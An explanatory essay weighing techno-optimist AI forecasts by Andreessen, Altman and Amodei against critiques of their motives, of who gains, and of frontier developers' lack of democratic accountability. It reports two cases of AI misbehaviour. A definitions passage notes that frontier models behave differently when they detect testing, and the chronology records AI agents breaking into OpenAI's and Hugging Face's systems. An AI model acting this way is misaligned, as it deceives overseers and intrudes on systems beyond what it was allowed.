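# Techno-Optimist Visions of AI: Economic and Political Critiques, and the Case for Democratic Oversight of Frontier Developers

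## The companies, the promises and the terms of the dispute

A handful of private companies train the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Their leaders and investors predict that these systems will speed up science, cure diseases and make whole societies much richer. Critics make three arguments in response, which people often conflate in public debate: that the predictions serve the people who profit from them, that most people may see little of the gains, and that nobody outside the companies has authorised what they do or has the power to stop it.

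Anthropic, the company behind the AI model Claude, gives its purpose as building advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity" in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company files before selling shares to the public. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that a leaked version of the prospectus laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and also included a warning to investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

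### Who counts as a frontier developer

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. Training means running vast amounts of text, images and code through specialised chips until the model performs well. The term excludes firms that build apps on other companies' models and firms that mainly sell the chips, such as Nvidia.

In December 2026 five companies clearly qualify as frontier developers: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic; Google, which makes Gemini; Meta; and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which SpaceX now owns. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's resources, names the same five as the best-resourced. Chinese developers such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot also qualify if "near" the frontier is read generously, and Microsoft is a borderline case because it has begun to train its own models.

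California's frontier AI law, SB 53, uses a different test, based on the amount of computation used to train a model rather than what the model can do. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning, as Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* explains. Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a frontier developer. Some duties apply only to "large" developers, which the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) describes as those with more than $500 million in annual revenue; an earlier draft set the threshold at $100 million, according to the California Assembly's analysis of the bill. The largest training run that Epoch AI knew of in mid-2026 used about 5 × 10^26 operations, and the group finds that training runs have grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020. The law's computation threshold is therefore only about one year's growth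 below that run. Because the threshold is fixed, it will cover more companies every year, whether or not they get closer to the leaders.

### Why so few companies can compete

The main barrier is the cost of computing power, or "compute". According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. At the 2026 rate, $433 million would cover about four days.

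Most of this money goes into work other than the training run that produces a finished model. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used about $5 billion of compute for research and development in 2024, with only a tenth going to final training runs for the models it released and the rest to experiments, artificial training data and basic research. A newcomer has to pay for this kind of research as well as the final run, unless it can learn from someone else's research.

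Few companies can own the largest AI data centres. The largest that Epoch AI had identified by mid-2026, which Amazon and Anthropic share at New Carlisle, Indiana, cost about $35 billion. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, puts the combined 2026 investment plans of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at $720–740 billion. Spending on this scale is a strain even for them. Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, reported that Amazon's free cash flow, the money left after investment, fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion in a year.

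Epoch AI found that OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their compute from cloud companies. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through online marketplaces that Amazon, Google and Microsoft run. Fried (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*, pointed out that those three companies are also Anthropic's investors, suppliers and competitors. Chinese companies together owned just over 5 per cent of leading AI computing power at the end of 2025, less than any one of the biggest American cloud companies owned.

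Chip scarcity alone does not explain why there are so few frontier developers. The five that exist probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so a newcomer with enough money could in principle outbid other buyers for the rest. Following also costs less than leading, because a rival that learns which methods work can skip much of the exploration. Some rivals try to learn by distillation, which means querying a competitor's model an immense number of times and training on the answers. Anthropic disclosed that 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who were breaking its terms or policies, and some outside experts suspect that much of this was distillation. The barrier to entry is therefore high for a company that wants to reach the frontier first, but noticeably lower for one content to arrive later.

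The cost of compute also bears on the promises. Fried's report puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing at $637 billion, while Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, counts roughly $800 billion. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and at that rate even the lower figure equals more than nine years of revenue. Anthropic must make minimum payments however little capacity it uses, while many of its customers pay by use and have made no long commitment. It therefore needs its sales to grow very fast for years, and investors to believe that they will.

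### The terms

Transformative AI is AI that would change the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. The term refers to the size of the change, whether good or bad, so both people who hope for such AI and people who dread it can use it. President Trump has predicted that AI will eclipse the industrial revolution.

Techno-optimism is the view that faster technological progress, left mostly to markets, is the main source of human welfare. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published a manifesto for it in 2023. Techno-optimism is a stronger position than hope about technology. Someone who expects AI to cure cancer but wants a public agency to decide how fast companies may build it is not a techno-optimist in this sense.

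Political economy is the study of how wealth and political power shape each other. In *Democracy should have the keys* (2026), Karen Kornbluh, who ran the White House's National AI Office, applies it to AI by asking who holds power in an AI economy and to whom they answer. In this approach, chips, cloud services, models and apps matter less as inventions than because a few companies control them together.

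Legitimacy is a rightful claim to make decisions that bind or endanger others. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) takes a test for it from political philosophy: the people whom a decision binds must be able to see the reasons for it, and reasonable people must be able to accept those reasons. A good outcome is not enough, just as a stranger who takes your car without asking has no right to do so even if they drive it home safely.

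Accountability is a duty to explain decisions to an independent body that can question them and impose consequences. Rost, following the political scientist Mark Bovens, divides it into three parts: information, debate and judgment. Bank supervision has all three. A bank must give its supervisor figures on its loans and reserves (information). The supervisor's examiners can require the managers to explain, for example, why they lent so much to property developers (debate). If the answers are bad, the supervisor can order the bank to hold more capital, fine it or withdraw its licence (judgment). The examiners need the figures to know what to ask, and without the penalties the managers could give a polite answer and carry on lending.

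*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) calls that last failure "answerability", meaning a duty to explain without any consequences. The paper argues that outside checks on AI companies mostly stop there, since independent evaluators can examine a model and warn about it but cannot halt it.

Rost's example of full oversight is the US Food and Drug Administration's regulation of medical devices that contain AI. Makers submit evidence before they sell a device, advisory committees and Congress ask questions, and the agency can order a recall or take the device off the market. This rating is one analyst's judgment, and Rost stresses that the comparison with frontier AI is limited. The agency's reviewers can still assess the narrow systems they deal with, but recent frontier models can detect that someone is testing them and behave differently, so an overseer might have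 every test result and still be misinformed.

Democratic oversight is supervision by bodies that answer to the public and can compel information, changes or a halt. Self-regulation means rules that companies write, check and enforce themselves. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare the difference to football, where nobody calls their own fouls. In practice the two can overlap. Rosenbacke and colleagues also note that bank supervision began as an agreement among the banks and that legislation made it binding only later. Basu describes the White House accord on AI that six companies signed in September 2026 as formalising industry self-regulation, but the accord also provides for outside evaluators.

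### Three claims that stand or fall separately

The motive claim is that forecasts of abundance serve those who profit from them. It concerns why people make and repeat these forecasts and is not direct evidence about whether they will come true, since people who profit from a forecast may still be right.

The distribution claim is that AI's gains may go mainly to the owners of chips, models and shares, leaving little for workers and everyone else. The authority claim is that developers make decisions that endanger or bind the public without public authority to do so, and that nobody outside the companies can stop them.

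Each of these claims can be true while the others are false. If AI turned out to be only a useful office product, competition passed the savings on to customers, and no model could do serious harm, executives might still have talked up the technology to sell shares. In that case, only the claim about motive would be true. If the forecasts were honest and an elected government licensed every large training run, the owners of AI might still keep nearly all the new income, because licensing powers do not include the power to tax profits. Or a country might tax AI companies heavily and send every household a cheque, yet leave a few executives to decide whether to train a system that they themselves call dangerous.

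Critics disagree about how good AI is. Rosenbacke and colleagues take its power very seriously. They accept industry leaders' statements that progress is too fast and that no company can slow it alone. From these they argue that nobody is in a position to say no, because companies compete, investors reward speed, and governments have no power beyond their borders. Kornbluh argues from precedent, so the argument does not depend on how powerful the models are. Uber said that it did not employ drivers and Airbnb said that it was not a hotel, and in Kornbluh's view AI companies are doing the same when they present themselves as too new for the old rules. From there Kornbluh argues both that the economy is failing ordinary families and that a few companies answer to nobody.

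A critic who thinks AI is overrated can hold these views too. A chatbot that does a call-centre job slightly worse and much more cheaply would add little to national output, but it could still move income from staff to shareholders. A system can also have power over people without being clever, so the weakness of the technology does not settle the question of authority. Rost discusses COMPAS, a statistical program that some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. Researchers found it barely better than untrained volunteers. Defendants cannot inspect the method because it is a trade secret, and an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica found that COMPAS wrongly marked Black defendants as high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. COMPAS is far from the frontier, and requiring its owner to disclose the method would be a fairly simple remedy.

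Not everyone inside the companies rejects the critics' claims. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the White House accord but called it only "a start", and had already urged the whole industry to slow down. A person can expect enormous benefits from AI and still think its makers should not be the only ones in charge of it.

### Chronology, 2023 to autumn 2026

- **October 2023:** Marc Andreessen publishes *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*.
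- **November 2023:** OpenAI's board dismisses its chief executive, Sam Altman, and reinstates him within a week.
- **September 2024:** California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoes SB 1047, a bill on frontier AI safety.
- **October 2024:** Dario Amodei publishes the essay *Machines of Loving Grace*.
- **July 2025:** President Trump signs an order promoting exports of American AI, according to VOA's *Trump Advances US Leadership in AI*.
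- **September 2025:** Newsom signs SB 53.
- **May–July 2026:** AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and tests break into parts of its own systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models.
- **1 June 2026:** Anthropic files confidentially to sell shares, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026).
- **September 2026:** Amodei calls on the industry to slow the pace of frontier AI, and Altman agrees.
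- **21 September 2026:** A United Nations scientific panel publishes a brief on the OpenAI incident.
- **29 September 2026:** OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia sign the White House accord.
- **26 October 2026:** Anthropic makes its share filing public.
- **29 October 2026:** Alphabet, Google's parent company, loses about $500 billion in market value after its quarterly results.

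## The optimists' case for rapid private development

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, has written the most complete argument for letting private companies develop technology as fast as they can. *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023) reads like a creed, with short declarations that often begin "We believe", but a chain of economic reasoning runs through it. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic share many of Andreessen's hopes, but neither accepts all of that reasoning.

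### Growth, markets and falling prices

Andreessen starts with growth, which he takes to be the source of everything else people want. An economy can grow by adding people, using more natural resources, or improving its technology. He argues that only technology can keep growth going indefinitely, because rich countries are losing population and resources have physical and political limits. He uses "technology" broadly to mean any knowledge or tool that lets people make more with less, an effect economists measure as productivity.

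Markets then pass the gains from the inventor to the public. When a manufacturer finds a way to make a lamp with half the labour, its costs drop. Competitors copy the method and charge less, so the price of lamps drops too. Households spend what they save on something else, and other companies hire people to make it. Andreessen therefore measures abundance by falling prices, and counts every price cut as a pay rise for buyers. He wants AI and cheap energy to push prices down until physical goods cost as little as pencils, which people lend without minding if they don't get them back.

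He has since applied this to the outcome critics fear most. In an interview covered by Fortune (2025), he argued that even if AI did automate work on a huge scale, the result would be "hyper-deflation of prices", and services that are expensive today would become cheap or free.

Falling prices, however, help people only in proportion to what they have to spend. If all prices halve, a household with $40,000 a year can buy what $80,000 bought before. But if the machines that halved the prices also cut the household's income to $15,000, it can buy only what $30,000 bought before, which leaves it worse off. The argument from prices therefore depends on showing that people will keep their incomes. It also depends on competition, since a company with no rivals can cut its costs without cutting its prices. Andreessen counts monopolies and cartels among his enemies and believes that markets prevent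 them. It is unclear whether markets will do so in AI, where there are five companies at the frontier and entry costs are in the billions.

### Hayek and the limits of planning

Andreessen takes his case against government direction from the economist Friedrich Hayek. In a 1945 essay, *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek argued that the knowledge an economy depends on is scattered among millions of people and that nobody can collect it. In one of his examples, the price of tin rises because a mine closes or someone finds a valuable new use for the metal. Users all over the world then use less of it, although hardly any of them know why the price rose. A planner who wanted the same result would have to find out what each user could do without, and the answers would be out of date before they had all arrived.

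Applied to AI, the argument is that no ministry can know in advance which uses will prove valuable, whereas thousands of companies can try things out and drop whatever customers do not buy. This is a strong argument against a state plan for AI products, but a much weaker one against safety rules. A government can ban lead in petrol without knowing how much petrol each driver wants. Prices also leave out harm to people outside the transaction. The price of an AI subscription reflects its value to the subscriber and its cost to the supplier, but not the harm done when someone else uses the AI to attack a hospital's computers.

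The economist Erik Brynjolfsson has a different objection, which Amodei cites in a footnote to *Machines of Loving Grace*. Large companies such as Walmart and Uber may now hold enough information centrally to understand consumers better than any decentralised process could. If Brynjolfsson is right, Hayek's claim about who knows most needs revising, in favour of big companies rather than governments. Amodei doubts that even a very capable AI could centrally plan an economy, and adds that governments should not hand economic policy to such a system even if it could.

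### The cost of delay

Andreessen believes that any slowing of AI will lead to deaths that AI could have prevented, from causes such as car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war. He calls such deaths "a form of murder".

The moral concern that Andreessen cites against delaying AI, that lives would be lost, can also justify a delay. Suppose that advanced AI would save 10 million lives a year, and that rushing it carries some risk of a catastrophe that would kill all 8 billion people alive. A year's delay would then save more lives than it lost, on average, if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by more than 10 million divided by 8 billion, which is about an eighth of one percentage point. Someone who thinks a year of extra safety work would achieve that should therefore favor the delay.

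Andreessen leaves out the risks of AI because he does not believe in them. He lists "existential risk" among the names of what he calls a six-decade campaign of demoralisation against technology. Amodei considers both benefits and risks, and thinks most people underestimate how good AI could be and how bad its risks could be. They disagree about how large the risk is, and calling delay murder does not help settle that question.

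The number of lives that faster AI development would save is also less certain than it looks. Amodei points out that cells grow at their own pace and that trials on human patients take years. When a slow trial is holding up a treatment, getting a more capable model a year sooner would save few lives.

### Who keeps the value of an invention

Andreessen argues that the public gains more from technology than its makers do. Citing the economist William Nordhaus, he writes that innovators capture only about 2 per cent of the value their technology creates, while the other 98 per cent goes to society as social surplus. He concludes that innovation in a market is philanthropic by a ratio of 50 to 1.

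Nordhaus published the estimate in 2004, in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*. Schumpeterian profits are those a company earns from an innovation above the normal return on its capital and the risks it takes. Nordhaus studied American business outside farming from 1948 to 2001, and estimated how much of the gain from rising productivity went to profits instead of lower prices. He found that innovators captured about 7 per cent of the gain at first, and judged that this share then shrank by about 20 per cent a year as competitors caught up. Over the whole life of the innovations, their share came to 2.2 per cent.

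An innovation worth $100 a year to the economy would thus bring its maker $7 in the first year, $5.60 in the second and about 75 cents in the eleventh, while everyone else went on benefiting. Economists discount later years, giving them less weight than earlier ones. If the innovation's yearly value stays constant, the innovator's share of its total discounted value is *a* × *r* ÷ (*r* + *d*), where *a* is the innovator's initial share, *d* is the rate at which that share shrinks each year and *r* is the discount rate. With *a* at 7 per cent, *d* at 20 per cent and *r* at about 9 per cent, the innovator's share is 2.2 per cent.

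The result depends heavily on competition. If innovators captured 30 per cent at first and rivals eroded that by only 5 per cent a year, the same formula would give them 19 per cent of the total. Nordhaus's figure is an average over half a century of American business, most of it much less concentrated than frontier AI, so it cannot show which of these two cases AI will resemble. The small number of frontier developers suggests a high share, but following a leader costs less than leading, which suggests a low one. Wheatley (2026), in *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered...*, adds that Chinese companies release models that anyone can download and that are far cheaper to run than the leading American ones.

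The figure also excludes the ordinary return on capital, which Nordhaus treats as a cost of doing business. This matters little for a software start-up that needs little capital, but Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together planned to invest more than $700 billion in 2026. A normal return of 10 per cent on that one year's spending would pay their shareholders over $70 billion a year, on top of any extra profit of the kind Nordhaus measured.

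Nordhaus also did not estimate how the remaining 98 per cent is divided. "Society" in Andreessen's sentence includes a patient who gets a cheaper diagnosis, a bank that replaces its clerks with software, the bank's shareholders and the clerks. The figure is good evidence that inventors have usually kept little of the value of what they invent, but it would be the same whether everyone gained equally or a tenth of the population got nearly everything.

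### Comparative advantage and Amodei's reply

Andreessen answers the worry about jobs with comparative advantage, an idea from the nineteenth-century economist David Ricardo. Even someone who is better than everyone else at everything gains by buying most things from other people, because making them would take time away from other work. Andreessen holds that in a properly free market this guarantees high employment whatever the level of technology.

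Suppose an AI system can write 10,000 reports or answer 1,000 phone calls in an hour, while a person can write 10 reports or answer 10 calls. The AI is better at both, but in the time it takes to answer one call, it could write ten reports, while the person could write only one. If the AI's hours are limited, its owner does best to keep it on reports and pay the person to take calls. If the owner pays the equivalent of five reports per call, the owner gives up half as much for each call as by using the AI, and the person earns the equivalent of 50 reports an hour instead of 10.

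The example works because the AI's hours are limited. Suppose instead that the owner can run as many copies as the work requires, at $1 an hour each. A call then costs the owner a tenth of a cent, and nobody will pay a person more than that. At ten calls an hour, the person earns one cent an hour. Comparative advantage still holds, in that the person still has something to sell, but it doesn't guarantee a wage that anyone could live on.

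Amodei accepts the argument for the near future but rejects it for the long run. As long as AI does only 90 per cent of a job, he wrote in 2024, people can do ten times as much of the remaining tenth, and their pay may well rise. But he thinks AI will eventually be so capable and so cheap that the argument stops applying and the present economic system no longer makes sense. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he explained that if AI systems are thousands of times more productive than people, even tiny transaction costs could make trading with people not worthwhile, and human wages may be very low even where people have something to offer.

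Andreessen also argues that technology raises wages because employers pay a worker roughly what an extra hour of that worker's time adds to output, and technology makes each hour add more. He says three hundred years of history support this. Amodei agrees about the history. Better ploughs made farmers more productive and raised their earnings, and when machines took over almost all farm work, people moved to factories and later to offices. The share of Americans living on farms has fallen from about 90 per cent 250 years ago to a few per cent now.

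He would nevertheless bet "pretty strongly" against a repeat. A farm worker replaced by a threshing machine could learn to run a factory machine, a job the threshing machine could not do. AI may be able to do the new jobs too. It is improving much faster than people can retrain, and it is moving from mediocre to expert work in many fields at once, so the least able workers may have nowhere to go. Developers also find each model's weaknesses and train the next one to remove them. For example, they soon corrected early image generators' tendency to draw hands with the wrong number of fingers, a defect many people had thought permanent.

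History supports Andreessen, then, on technologies that replace some human abilities and leave others scarce, but it has no example of a technology that replaces nearly all of them. The price of running AI also matters, because while chips are scarce and expensive, the owner of an AI system has good reason to reserve it for the most valuable work and leave the rest to people. In *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), Altman expects the cost of machine intelligence to fall close to the cost of the electricity it uses. That would fulfil Andreessen's hope of nearly free services, but it would also severely limit what anyone would pay a person to do the same work. The manifesto promises both abundance through falling prices and high wages for everyone, and the better AI gets, the harder it becomes to have both.

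### What Altman and Amodei promise, and by when

The most detailed forecast of benefits is in Amodei's essay of October 2024. It defines "powerful AI" as a system that would be smarter than a Nobel prizewinner in most fields, could work alone for weeks on a task, and would run in millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and thinks it could come as early as 2026, or much later. His predictions cover the five to ten years after it arrives.

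Amodei estimates how much AI could speed up science by asking what would still limit progress if intelligence were plentiful. Experiments take time, some data do not exist, and some systems are too chaotic to predict. He argues that biology is nevertheless limited mainly by a shortage of talent. Perhaps one major discovery a year drives more than half of the field's progress, and the same few researchers make many of these discoveries. Often, they could have been made earlier. Scientists had known about CRISPR, a bacterial defense mechanism, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool. Amodei infers that many discoveries remain unmade because no one has made the connection, and that powerful AI could make them at ten times the present rate or more. That would compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. He doubts that AI could compress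 a century into a single year, because many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.

If Amodei is right, AI would help prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious diseases, cut cancer deaths by 95 per cent or more, cure most mental illness, and extend the human lifespan to about 150 years. On the essay's fastest timetable, this would happen between about 2031 and 2036. He describes the list as guesswork and says its details will almost certainly prove wrong. The step from CRISPR to a tenfold speed-up is also open to doubt, because it relies on discoveries that succeeded. Ideas that work look obvious afterwards, and the essay has no count of the promising ones that able scientists pursued for decades without success.

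Altman gives more dates but explains his reasoning less. He wrote that 2025 had brought AI agents that do real cognitive work, that 2026 would probably bring systems that can work out new insights, and that 2027 might bring robots that can do tasks in the physical world. He expects feedback loops to drive this progress. AI would speed up AI research, so that a decade's progress might take a year or even a month, and profits from AI would pay for more data centres. Once people have built the first million humanoid robots, the robots could mine, drive and run factories to build more robots. In the 2030s, intelligence and energy would become "wildly abundant", and with both, and with good governance, people could have almost anything else. He says little about how long any of these loops would take to get going or what might stall them.

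### Who shares and who decides

Altman admits that whole classes of jobs will disappear. He expects people to find new things to do, as they did after the industrial revolution, and thinks the world will grow rich so quickly that it can consider policies it could never afford before, though he does not say which in his essay. He proposes first solving the alignment problem, which means making sure that AI systems reliably do what people want over the long term, and then making superintelligence cheap, widely available and "not too concentrated with any person, company ...". In this plan people share in AI mainly by using it, and he does not mention them owning it or receiving part of its profits.

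Amodei said he was less confident that AI's benefits would be widely shared than that AI would produce new inventions. Income per person was about $2,000 a year in sub-Saharan Africa and $75,000 in the United States, and he wrote that it would be a "terrible moral failure" if AI enriched only the rich world. He guessed that perhaps half of the health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years. His "dream scenario" for developing economies was growth of 20 per cent a year, half from better economic decisions made with AI's help and half from the natural spread of new technology. Within rich countries, he expected markets to make new treatments cheaper and voters to demand access to them, but he considered inequality of wealth a harder problem.

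Neither Andreessen nor Amodei sees basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone, as the answer, but they have opposite reasons. Andreessen thinks it would turn people into "zoo animals to be farmed by the state", because people need to be useful. He does not oppose welfare as such, and argues that market profits pay for a system that protects the vulnerable. Amodei expects most people's labour to lose its economic value, so he thinks a large basic income might be needed but would be only a small part of the solution.

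The three also disagree about who should be in charge. Andreessen would leave decisions to buyers and sellers in the market, and he is especially harsh about experts he calls "unelected, and unaccountable". Altman wants users to have a great deal of freedom within "broad bounds society has to decide on", but he names no parliament, agency or vote through which society would decide. Amodei calls it dangerous to see companies as shaping the world on their own. He argues for a coalition of democracies that would lead in powerful AI, partly so that China does not, and would work closely with private developers. In these texts, none of the three names a public body that could order a developer to stop.

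### How the optimists had moved by late 2026

Andreessen has changed his position least. In March 2026 he dismissed the idea that AI was causing layoffs, saying that companies had far too many staff and that AI was the "silver bullet excuse" for cutting them (Angelo, 2026). In May his partner David George called an AI job apocalypse a "complete fantasy" (Fortune, 2026). The firm's summary of a conversation that month presents AI as giving one person abilities that once took a team of experts (Andreessen and Rogan, 2026). Andreessen's one new argument, made to Lenny's Newsletter in *The real AI boom hasn't even started yet*, is that AI is arriving just as populations shrink and productivity weakens, so it will fill gaps as well as replace workers. That is a reasonable point about countries with too few workers, but it does not answer Amodei's worry that machines could also do the remaining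 jobs.

Amodei has moved furthest. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described his January 2026 essay as a sequel to his 2024 essay, but the new one is about the dangers of AI. He predicts that AI could displace half of all entry-level office jobs within one to five years. He also says the 2024 essay suggested that yearly growth of 10 to 20 per cent might be possible, but does not mention that it gave the 20 per cent figure only as a dream scenario for developing countries.

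Amodei's greatest economic fear is a concentration of wealth that will "break society". John D. Rockefeller's fortune amounted to about 2 per cent of American national output, which would be roughly $600 billion today, and Elon Musk already had about $700 billion. Amodei can imagine AI and chip companies that together take in $3 trillion a year, are worth $30 trillion and give their owners fortunes well into the trillions. This is hard to reconcile with Andreessen's claim that the makers of a technology keep only about 2 per cent of its value. If $30 trillion were 2 per cent of what AI was worth to the world, the total would be $1,500 trillion, more than ten years of the world's present output. The comparison is rough, because part of the $30 trillion would be an ordinary return on capital. Still, unless AI is worth something on that scale, its owners will keep much more than 2 per cent of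 its value.

Amodei's remedies include philanthropy and progressive taxes, perhaps with a special tax on AI companies. He warns other billionaires that if they oppose a well-designed tax, they will get a bad one "designed by a mob". He counts AI companies among the actors that might seize too much power, and thinks ordinary corporate governance, which exists to protect shareholders and prevent fraud, is unlikely to be enough to prevent this. In January he called stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", but by September he was asking the whole industry to slow down.

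Altman's position has shifted in several directions. In April 2026 he published a set of principles that described two futures, one in which a few companies control superintelligence and one in which people everywhere have it. The Decoder pointed out that he left out a third, a market of many competing providers, and that OpenAI could stay at the centre while describing itself as a force for decentralisation. In *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026), published in June, he and OpenAI's chief scientist compared AI to the arrival of electricity in rural America, whose benefits were uneven before they spread. The plan also rejected the goal of automating everything, and TechRadar headlined its article *Entirely automating everything is not the future we want*. In July Altman went beyond access and proposed giving 5 per cent of OpenAI's shares to an American sovereign wealth fund,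 according to *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Proposes 5% Equity Stake* (2026).

By August Altman was conceding that the economic effects would come more slowly than he had expected after OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023. In the interview that Wheatley covered, he still predicted the greatest boom in small businesses ever seen. He also worried that fear of AI escaping human control would lead people to "trade off a lot of liberty for safety" and leave a few companies or people in charge. Wheatley took this as a dig at Amodei, whom Altman did not name. A month later Altman agreed with Amodei's call to slow down, so they may disagree more about who should set limits on AI than about whether it needs them. Parekh (2026) noted in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero* that Altman argued on a podcast in the autumn against building a single superintelligence.

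Musk made the boldest prediction in July 2026, when he told *The Economist* that by 2036 AI and robots would produce more goods and services than people could consume, so that money would no longer matter and deflation would be the main economic problem. This takes Andreessen's prediction of falling prices to its limit, but robots cannot make more of everything. Land beside a particular lake is limited, for example, and people will still need some way to decide who gets it. *Elon Musk's vision of a post-money future got mocked* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Vinod Khosla, another technology investor, added a condition to the forecast, writing that money would stop mattering "only if the politics permits this great abundance".

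## The argument that optimistic forecasts serve investors

A forecast has effects long before anyone can check it. Investors who believe that AI will soon transform the economy will fund companies that lose money today, and governments that believe it will hesitate to slow those companies down. Critics of techno-optimism think these effects largely explain why the forecasts are so grand and so frequent. Many also doubt the forecasts, but their argument about motive does not depend on the forecasts being wrong.

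The AI Now Institute, a research group that campaigns against concentrated corporate power in technology, has published the fullest version of the argument. Its *Artificial Power* (Brennan, Kak and West, 2025) focuses on artificial general intelligence (AGI), the industry's usual name for a system that could match people across most kinds of mental work.

### How a forecast pays before it comes true

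The promise of AGI is central to how AI companies attract investment, according to the AI Now Institute, because their present earnings cannot justify their spending. When its report came out, OpenAI had lost $5 billion in a year and investors valued it at $300 billion. Even a small chance of an enormous payoff can support such a valuation. Suppose an investor sees a 4 per cent chance that a company will one day be worth $10 trillion, and expects it otherwise to be worth nothing. Ignoring any discount for time, the company is worth $400 billion today. If the forecast were $1 trillion at the same odds, it would be worth $40 billion, even with the same products, customers and losses. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed to define AGI in financial terms, as a system that could generate $100 billion in profits.

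As spending grows, more people stand to lose if the forecast fails. AI Now Institute's *Too Big to Fail*, a chapter of the same report, points out that Microsoft, Google and Meta paid for much of the boom themselves, and that seven technology companies made up more than 30 per cent of the S&P 500, the main index of American shares. A person with a pension in an index fund therefore loses money if investors stop believing in AI, even if that person has never used a chatbot.

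Talk of AGI also makes the present course look inevitable. If one company does not build it, the reasoning goes, another will, so a government that objects can only change who gets there first. AI Now thinks this gives governments an excuse to do nothing about the effects AI already has. O'Sullivan notes in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* that since the mid-twentieth century researchers have been promising human-level AI within a couple of decades. A date like that is close enough to justify investing now, but too far away for anyone to have to answer for it. This objection is weaker against some recent forecasts. Altman tied particular advances to 2025, 2026 and 2027, so anyone can soon check whether he was right.

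If developing AGI is a race, a country that holds back helps its rivals. Opponents of regulation used the race with China to argue against a federal data protection law, a package of antitrust reforms in 2022 and a bill on AI accountability, according to AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0*. The same argument now supports subsidies and public investment, and OpenAI has used it to argue that national security requires a broad right to train models on copyrighted work. But companies cannot always control how others use the argument. Washington also acted on it by restricting exports of advanced chips, which closed a large market to Nvidia.

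Finally, a grand enough forecast can be used to put off questions about AI's downsides. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, dismissed worries about AI's energy use by saying that people are not set up to solve climate change together anyway. On this view, building more data centres makes sense because AGI has the best chance of solving the problem. AI Now calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", since any present downside looks small compared with a machine that will fix everything. Someone who proposes to build AGI first can leave it to work out how to remove carbon from the air and how much, while someone who proposes carbon capture has to explain both.

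AI Now also cites a precedent from the 1980s, when the Reagan administration spent $1 billion of public money on a Strategic Computing Initiative because it hoped for new weapons and feared that Japan would dominate AI. The programme did not meet its own goals. This shows that bold promises and fear of a rival can attract a lot of money for technology that does not yet work, but it is not evidence that today's technology will also fail.

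### Two competitors with the same story

AI Now infers the companies' interests from what their forecasts achieve. Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, studies the wording of forecasts in two chief executives' essays. These are Altman's *The Intelligence Age*, about 1,000 words long and dated September 2024, and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, published the following month and about ten times as long. Barkett uses critical discourse analysis, a form of close reading that examines what a text presents as natural and what it leaves out. The study treats each essay as an attempt to establish a "sociotechnical imaginary", a shared public vision of the good society that technology will bring. Scholars first developed that idea to describe government plans, such as South Korea's for nuclear power.

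Barkett finds four habits that the essays share. Two of the four concern how the writers present their predictions. Both distance themselves from hype and then make enormous promises. Amodei, for example, says he is put off by AI leaders who talk like prophets, then predicts the defeat of most diseases. Both also describe AGI as the next step in history rather than the result of decisions people made and investors funded. Altman reduces decades of research and spending to three words, "deep learning worked", and Amodei writes that AI would speed humanity towards where it "was already headed".

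Altman and Amodei both admit risks, but in Barkett's reading the admissions change nothing. Altman, for example, raises the loss of jobs and then observes that nobody today wishes they were a lamplighter. Both also make their companies seem indispensable without treating them as businesses. Neither essay discusses revenue, investors or competitors, and Anthropic's name appears only twice in Amodei's.

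Two rivals with different attitudes to risk have good reason to tell the public different stories, so Barkett attributes the similarity between their stories partly to the position they share. Any company that builds a risky technology at the frontier, with few rules and a great deal of money at stake, has to explain why it should be the one to do so. Barkett concedes that the companies may also have copied each other, or may both gain when the public believes in AGI, and so claims only that strategy is not the whole explanation. Disclosure rules might change the pattern if it were a public relations choice, but if it comes from the companies' position, a new chief executive would soon write much the same essay.

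Two essays are too few to separate these explanations, and Barkett did not study whether readers believed the essays. The claim that the admissions change nothing is also too strong. Barkett quotes Amodei's openness to a thousand years of biological progress in five to ten years, but omits a limit he puts on the forecast in the same passage, where he doubts that a century of progress could fit into one year.

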